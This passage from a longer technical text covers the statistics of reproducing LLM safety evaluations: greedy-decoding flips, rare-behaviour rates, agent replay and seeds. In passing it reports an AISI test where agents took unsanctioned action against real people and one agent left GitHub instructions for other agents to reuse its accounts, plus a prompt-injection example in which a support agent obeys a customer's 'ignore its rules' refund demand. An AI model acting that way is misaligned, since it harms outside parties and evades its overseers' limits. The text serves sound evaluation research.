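Individual flips are a serious problem when a study compares models with similar scores. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) give an example from November 2026 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse more harmful requests, and compared the original with three retrained versions named after their training methods. ES tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. ESPG does the same but also pulls the weights back toward their original values. GRPO is a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

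The team gave all four versions the same 200 harmful prompts and collected one greedy answer to each. They did this twice, with the same weights and recorded settings. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response, including the visible reasoning, was unsafe. The last column of the table comes from a larger test with eight answers per prompt, sampled at temperature 0.6.

| Version | Unsafe, first greedy run | Unsafe, second greedy run | Unsafe, eight samples per prompt |
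|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 15.4% |
| ES | 25 of 200 | 25 of 200 | 13.8% |
| ESPG | 11 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 9.9% |
| GRPO | 20 of 200 | 11 of 200 | 15.2% |

GRPO seems to have made the model less safe in the first run, but in the second run the GRPO model is the safest of the four. A team that ran the test only once could therefore have published either conclusion.

At most 1 in 100 responses was identical in the two runs. Pairs typically matched for the first 400 to 500 characters and then diverged. Latif and colleagues note that batch-dependent rounding would produce this pattern, but they did not repeat the runs with batch-invariant kernels, so the cause is unconfirmed. Kadadekar's texts were much more stable, probably because his small models gave shorter answers, while VibeThinker writes out long reasoning first.

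#### Whether the judge could explain the reversal

The judge was too consistent for its random errors to explain the change. Latif and colleagues had it label the saved responses from the second run five more times, and all five labels agreed in 98.67 percent of cases. The table uses the majority labels for that run. GRPO's unsafe rate in the second run was 5.5 points below the original model's with the initial single labels and 4.5 points below with the majority labels. In the first run, it was 3 points above. Repeating the judging therefore changed the difference by 1 point, compared with 7.5 points for repeating the whole test.

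A technical failure is an unlikely explanation for GRPO's safer scores, but it is harder to rule out. The script for the repeated judging counted failed calls to the judge as safe answers, and the team did not save how many calls failed. An outage while GRPO's responses were being scored would therefore have made GRPO look safer. But the outage would have had to affect most of a response's five new labels to change the majority, and GRPO had already looked safest in the original labels.

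The measured unsafe rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. On a shared set of responses, Claude Haiku labeled about 23 percent unsafe, a GPT model 16 percent and Claude Opus 11 percent. The choice of judge cannot explain the reversal, because the same judge scored both runs. But a rerun with a different judge could differ from the published rate by far more than any serving effect in Kadadekar's studies.

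If the judge did not cause the changes, many labels changed because the responses did. GRPO's count fell by 9, so at least 9 of its 200 labels, or 4.5 percent, flipped. That is nearly 30 times the corrected rate in Kadadekar's Study A, and the actual rate is higher if some flips canceled out. Results from small models with short answers are therefore a poor guide to reasoning models.

#### When a comparison can survive the noise

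Neither greedy run had shown a clear difference between GRPO and the original. Suppose two versions get different labels on 15 percent of the prompts, a plausible but assumed figure. By the formula from Kübler and colleagues, the difference between their unsafe rates then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points. Differences of +3.0 and −4.5 points are both within two standard deviations of zero, so two versions that were equally safe could easily have produced them. The larger test put the difference at −0.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.9 to +1.6.

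More answers per prompt help only with part of the uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an answer to prompt $i$ is unsafe. If a test uses $n$ prompts with $K$ independent answers each, the variance of the measured unsafe rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\text{E}\big[p_i(1 - p_i)\big]\right]$$

The first term reflects differences between prompts, and the second reflects variation between answers to the same prompt. If each prompt's answers were either all safe or all unsafe, the second term would be zero and extra answers to a prompt would add no information. If every prompt had the same 10 percent chance of an unsafe answer, eight answers to each prompt would be as informative as one answer each to eight times as many prompts. Real tests fall between these two cases. When two models answer the same prompts, part of the first term cancels out of the comparison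 because both models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Greedy answers from a shared server fit this formula less well, because answers collected under the same load may be identical. Random sampling makes the answers to a prompt vary independently, so averaging them works as intended, but the resulting score measures the model at a different temperature.

A larger difference persisted across runs. ESPG had a lower unsafe rate than ES in both greedy runs, by 7.0 and 3.5 points, and in the larger test, by 3.8 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.1). That interval applies only to these sets of weights. The team trained each version once, so a second training run with the same method could give a different result.

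## Rerunning a finding about a rare behaviour

A paper about a rare behaviour can claim that a particular transcript occurred, that the model shows the behaviour at temperature zero, or that it does so in a stated share of runs. A rerun tests each claim differently.

| Claim | What supports it | What a rerun without the behaviour shows |
|---|---|---|
| This transcript occurred | A trustworthy log, or an exact rerun under recorded conditions | Almost nothing |
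| The model does this at temperature zero | The same behaviour from the same engine with the same settings | The claim fails for the engine and load of the rerun |
| The model does this in 2 percent of runs | A compatible rate over many runs | Little after 50 runs, a lot after 500 |

### Checking a single transcript

A later run cannot show that an earlier one never happened. If text $i$ appears in a share $p_i$ of runs, the chance that two independent runs match is

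$$M = \sum_i p_i^2 \le \max_i p_i$$

For the Feynman answers from Thinking Machines Lab, $M$ is at most 7.8 percent, the share of the most common text. It would be 1.7 percent if the other 79 texts were equally common. The chance that a run matches a particular published text is that text's share. To have a 95 percent chance of reproducing the most common answer, a colleague would need 37 runs under similar load, compared with about 3,000 for a text that appears once in 1,000 runs.

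With an open-weight model, scoring the published transcript is easier than regenerating it. Someone checking the finding can feed the text through the model in one pass and compare each token with the model's top choice at that position. If the original run was greedy, every token should be the top choice or nearly tied with it. A token that scores far below the top choice usually suggests different weights, a fault or an edited transcript. A transcript that passes could still be fabricated, since someone could have picked the near-tied tokens by hand, but the check shows that the model could plausibly have produced it.

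If the original operator recorded enough to allow an exact rerun, that gives stronger evidence. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that issues a receipt with each answer, listing the random seed and the decoding rule. Anyone with the same setup can then regenerate the answer and compare the two. In a test with 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, the outputs matched in all 10,000 runs. The test compared hashes (short codes computed from the prompt, logits and tokens), so it would have caught differences too small to change a word. Logits from an A100 GPU differed from those of an H100 by about one part in ten million, so the checker needs the same type of GPU as the operator.

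### What "at temperature zero" leaves open

At temperature zero, a model on a batch-invariant engine gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so a single rerun with the same settings is enough to test a claim that the prompt produces a rare behaviour. That claim is incomplete on an ordinary shared server, because the answer also depends on the load.

The eight "New York City" answers among the 1,000 Feynman runs can stand in for a rare behaviour. If each new run had the same 0.8 percent chance, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once would be

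$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.008)} \approx 373$$

Eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent interval is about 0.4 to 1.6 percent, so the number of runs needed could be between 190 and 740.

All of these figures assume that the load pattern recurs. In the notation used earlier, the rate is

$$p = \sum_B w(B)\,\mathbf{1}[F(x, B, v) \text{ shows the behaviour}]$$

where $w(B)$ is how often the server processes the request alongside the batches $B$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights, hardware and software determine which batches lead to the behaviour, and other people's traffic determines how often those batches occur. Suppose "New York City" appears only when five to eight requests share the server at the critical token. (The range is invented.) A colleague who runs the same model on an otherwise idle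 machine always has a batch of one. That colleague would see "Queens" every time, and the ten-thousandth run would add nothing to the first.

A researcher looking for the rare branch of a greedy model should therefore vary the batch size on purpose. If the engine returns log probabilities, another method takes even less compute. One run shows the positions where the top two tokens are almost tied, and the researcher can force the second-placed token at each of them and let the model continue. This shows where the other branches lead, but not how often a real server takes them.

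### How many runs a rate needs

A behaviour that occurs with probability $p$ in each independent run is absent from all $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| True rate | Chance of no case in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.35% | 70% | 855 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The third row matches the share of safety labels that differed in Kadadekar's test of speculative decoding. Someone who repeated that test with 200 pairs of answers would have an even chance of finding no difference.

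The same formula gives an upper limit when a behaviour never appears. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 and using the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a behaviour that appears in none of 300 runs could still have a true rate of about 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs with no cases.

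When some cases do appear, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For $r$ cases in $n$ runs, with $\hat p = r/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Unlike the simpler formula $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, it never goes below zero, which matters for rare events.

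*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models with open internet access. In 10 runs (8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.4), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

If another institute repeated the 122 runs and found three cases, or 2.5 percent, the two results could still be consistent even though 2.5 percent lies outside the interval, because the second figure is uncertain too. By Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. The second institute would have to find two cases or fewer for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

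The overall rate also depends on the mix of models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | Up to about 7%, by the rule of three |

If the second institute gave each model the same number of runs, it should expect an overall rate of about 3.4 percent, even if no model had changed. A useful rerun therefore has to compare each model separately.

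Comparing two low rates takes far more runs than observing either of them. A researcher needs roughly 12,000 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 percent.

#### Stopping when the behaviour appears

These intervals assume that the researcher chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps running a prompt until the behaviour appears, then stops and reports "one case in $N$ runs", will usually overstate the rate. With a true rate $p$, the average of the reported rates is

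$$\text{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{-p \ln p}{1 - p}$$

For a behaviour with a true rate of 1 percent, that average is 4.7 percent. A careful rerun would find a much lower rate, even though the model and the server had not changed.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, offer a method that remains valid when the results so far determine which prompt to run next. It treats the rate for each prompt as uncertain and describes it with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the curve starts as Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) and the behaviour then appears in $r$ of $n$ runs, it becomes

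$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\; \beta + n - r)$$

With a flat prior ($\alpha = \beta = 1$), 300 runs without a case give a 95 percent upper limit of 0.99 percent, close to the 1 percent given by the rule of three. The method can also estimate how often the behaviour occurs on the worst prompt in a set, which an average over all prompts may hide.

The team used these curves to choose the prompt whose next run should reduce the uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this method took 43 to 44 percent fewer runs than spreading them evenly across prompts. It brought little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the tested model treated nearly all the prompts alike. A search for a rare behaviour may face the same problem, since most prompts will show no cases and give the method little information for choosing among them.

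### When noise shifts a rate and when runs are not independent

With random sampling, small rounding differences between runs have almost no effect on a rate. Suppose one choice between two tokens decides whether the behaviour occurs, and rounding changes the gap between their logits by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaged over many runs, the rate becomes approximately

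$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\sigma^2$$

Rounding raises low rates slightly. With a $\sigma$ of 0.125, the BF16 rounding step in the earlier examples, a rate of 1 percent becomes 1.008 percent, and a researcher would need millions of runs to notice the difference.

This calculation is valid only if the changes average out. Khatri's experiment supports this for batch size, because nearly equal numbers of probe verdicts changed in each direction. Changes that stay the same from run to run do not average out. If a provider compresses a snapshot or moves it to another type of GPU, the output for a given request may shift in a similar way every time, and more runs will only measure the shifted rate more precisely.

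Greedy decoding has no underlying rate to estimate, because with exact arithmetic the model would give "New York City" in either all of the runs or none.

Independence is a separate problem. If a researcher sends 50 copies of a greedy request at once, they may share a batch and return the same text, so they count as little more than one run. For bursts of $m$ runs whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of runs is

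$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

A thousand runs in 20 bursts of 50 are equivalent to only 20 independent runs if all the runs in a burst give the same result (a within-burst correlation of $\rho = 1$), and to about 170 if $\rho$ is 0.1. With $\rho$ at 0.1, seeing no instance of the behaviour puts an upper bound of about 1.8 percent on its rate, instead of the 0.3 percent that a thousand independent runs would give. Spreading the runs over different hours reduces the correlation.

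Random sampling normally makes runs independent, even within a burst, as long as each has its own seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the user sets another, according to the *Deterministic Inference* page of its documentation. A researcher who sends one prompt 1,000 times in this mode without setting a seed should therefore get the same text every time, even at a high temperature.

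Agents can also affect one another through the environment. During the AISI test, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The 122 runs were therefore not independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent. AISI and GitHub have since removed the material, so a rerun would start from different conditions.

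### Replaying a recorded run

An agent's run alternates between the model's actions and the results its tools return, and both can vary. Replay separates these two sources of variation by recording the model's outputs and reusing them instead of calling the model again.

Shah describes the principle in *Causal Agent Replay*. A recording holds the agent's full input before each step, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. To study step 5, the program keeps the first four actions, samples a new fifth action from the model and lets the run continue. Repeating this many times gives the rate of the bad outcome from that point.

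Suppose a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Requesting a new confirmation can't prevent the refund, because the agent has already issued it. Requesting a new decision sometimes prevents it, but so does restarting from the order lookup, because the model then makes the decision again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount.

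The method found the right step in artificial cases where Shah knew the answer. His demonstrations used simulated tools. He excludes real tools with lasting effects, since a program cannot take back an e-mail that an agent has sent.

#### How often replays match

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured variation in the tools alone. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed GPT-4o runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated versions of everyday apps, without calling any model. They made four attempts at each run, two with the declared settings and two with the random number generator reset before every step. They counted a replay as a match only if the printed output, database changes and final verdict all agreed in both attempts.

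With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched. Resetting the generator raised this to 68. Most of the difference came from login tokens, strings that the simulated apps create with a random expiry time when a user logs in. Of the 30 runs with at least two logins, one matched with the declared settings and 27 matched after the reset.

Many of the mismatches did not affect the outcome. When Liu and Lu compared only the database and the verdict, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the reset. But a replay can match on every check and still differ in a way that matters later. In one case, both versions had the same output, database and verdict. When the researchers then requested a password reset code in each, the databases diverged because the random number generators were in different states. Anyone who resumes an agent from a stored point needs to restore the generator's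 state too.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, combined replay with new runs of the model. Their agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. For one agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the team tried to rebuild 94 recorded runs by executing their commands again in a fresh copy of the environment, and succeeded with 70 (74 percent). The comparison ignored values such as timestamps, temporary file paths and memory addresses, which were masked by 26 rules. The other 24 runs printed values that differed each time and that no rule covered.

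The team then restarted the agent from many points in 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 restarts per run, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a new seed each time. The share of restarts that succeeded from a given point estimates the agent's chance of success there, so a sharp drop shows where the agent lost the task. The team called a task lost only after enough restarts without success to put the upper limit of the agent's chance below 15 percent.

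| Experiment | Fixed | Free to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lu, declared settings | The agent's recorded code | Tools and environment | 42 of 71 runs matched |
| Liu and Lu, generator reset | The agent's recorded code and the random numbers | The rest of the environment | 68 of 71 runs matched |
| Shen and colleagues, replay | The agent's recorded commands | Tools and environment | 70 of 94 runs matched |
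| Shen and colleagues, restarts | The history and environment up to one step | The model's later choices and their consequences | A success rate for each step tested |

None of the variation in the first three rows comes from the model, so a researcher who reran these agents from the start should expect mismatches even if the model were deterministic.

Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for restarts. Shen and colleagues used four AI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 66 percent of the 162 steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall.

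Restarts also reduce the number of runs needed to study a rare behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent deceives its user in 0.5 percent of all runs, but in 30 percent of runs that continue from step 20 of a published transcript. A 95 percent chance of seeing the deception again would take nine restarts from step 20, compared with 598 runs from the beginning. A restart that reproduces the deception confirms that the model behaves this way in that situation, but it doesn't confirm the 0.5 percent rate, which also depends on how often the agent gets into such a situation.

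### Whether deterministic tests hide rare dangers

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, argues against making identical output the default goal. Its authors object that one greedy answer per prompt hides everything else the model might write. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability $q$ whenever it samples at random. Over $k$ samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

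$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $k = 16$, this is about 15 percent. But if the greedy answer is safe, a test at temperature zero counts the request as perfectly safe. Users who regenerate answers, and attackers who try many times, will see answers the test missed.

The mathematics is correct and applies to many published safety tests, but the paper's numbers are much weaker evidence. A table shows, for seven models, the share of attacks that succeed with one greedy answer and the share that succeed in at least one of eight samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 6 and 32 percent. The text around the table attributes this pattern to "our simulations", so the figures should not count as measurements.

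The comparison would also be uneven with real data, because eight samples should include a harmful answer more often than one. If every request had the same 4.7 percent chance of a harmful answer per sample, which is below the greedy rate of 6 percent, 32 percent of requests would produce at least one in eight samples. If the chance varied between requests, the same 32 percent could come from an average per-sample rate anywhere from 4.7 to 32 percent.

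Measurements give the argument some support. When Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, the sampled answers had a higher unsafe rate than either greedy run for all four versions, though in one case by only 0.9 points. Greedy decoding can also overstate the unsafe rate. If a harmful opening has a probability of 51 percent and a refusal has 49, the greedy model complies every time, while a sampling model complies in about half of its answers.

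Deterministic engines don't have to use temperature zero, so none of this is an objection to the engines themselves. In September 2025, four months before the paper appeared, LMSYS gave users a separate seed for each request at any temperature. SGLang describes the purpose as getting "multiple diverse but reproducible responses", and *EigenAI* lets users vary the seed while keeping every answer checkable. A researcher can run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds, measure how often the harmful answer appears and publish the seeds that produced it. A colleague with the same setup can then reproduce a given case in one run instead of several hundred.

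The paper distinguishes between the goals of identical bits, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning. It accepts that identical output is useful for debugging and some audits, and that determinism makes a harmful answer easy to reproduce once someone has found it, which helps both attackers and auditors. Its argument is therefore strongest against testing each prompt only once, a problem that can be addressed by running each prompt with many seeds.

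A deterministic engine samples from the distribution of one setup, so it can still miss a behaviour that appears only under another number format or on other hardware. Also, if everyone uses the same published list of seeds, developers may select models that happen to do well on those seeds, which is a version of the risk described in the paper that models learn the quirks of a test. Using new seeds for each evaluation would avoid this.

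### Reading a failed rerun

Suppose a paper reports a behaviour in 20 of 1,000 sampled runs, and a colleague finds no cases. The first explanation to check is chance. If the true rate is 2 percent, 100 runs would produce no cases 13 percent of the time, so finding none is only weak evidence of a different rate. With 300 runs, this would happen 0.2 percent of the time. The published rate is also uncertain, but even at 1.3 percent, the bottom of its 95 percent interval, 300 runs would produce no cases only about 2 percent of the time.

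If chance is an unlikely explanation, the colleague needs to know how much the rate varies when nobody changes anything on purpose. Measuring that variation takes several sessions with the same prompt and settings, at different hours and on different days. The invented counts below each come from five sessions of 200 runs.

| Cases in each session | Total | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 10 of 1,000 | Ordinary chance within a stable setup |
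| 0, 0, 9, 1, 0 | 10 of 1,000 | Something changed between sessions |

The totals are equal, but only the first row fits a constant rate. For $J$ sessions of $m$ runs each, with $r_j$ cases in session $j$ and an overall rate $\bar p$, the usual test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{(r_j - m\bar p)^2}{m\bar p(1 - \bar p)}$$

If the rate is constant, this statistic should be near $J - 1$ (4 here) and should exceed 9.5 only about 5 percent of the time. The first row gives 1.0 and the second gives 31. The test is approximate for counts this small, but that doesn't explain a value of 31. The colleague would suspect the load, a faulty server that handled one session, or an update that someone later reversed.

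If the rate is stable across sessions but differs from the published one, that suggests a lasting difference. The weights, the hidden system prompt, the number format or the judge that labels the answers may have changed. An unchanged system fingerprint would make some of these less likely without ruling them out. The original authors can repeat their test to narrow down the cause. If they now find the lower rate too, something has changed since publication. If they still find the higher rate, the two teams' setups probably differ, and each team can run its judge on the other's transcripts.

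For an open-weight model, the colleague can also compare a hash of the weight files with the authors' hash to check whether both teams have the same weights. A batch-invariant engine then removes the effect of other requests. If the rate is still too low with the same weights, prompt and sampling settings, batching on the colleague's server cannot be the reason, but the original server may have had a fault or used a different number format. If an agent is involved, replaying the recorded actions first will reveal differences in the tools without calling the model.

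Customers of a closed model can't run these checks, but they can prepare for a later rerun by saving results on control prompts. The best controls have two common outcomes. If an update shifts the relevant logits by the same small amount everywhere, detecting the shift takes about 25 times fewer runs with a behaviour that occurs about 50 percent of the time than with one that occurs 1 percent of the time. If the rates of both the control outcomes and the rare behaviour change, the model or its serving stack has probably changed in a general way. If only the rare behaviour disappears, the developer may have trained the model against it, possibly because of the original paper.
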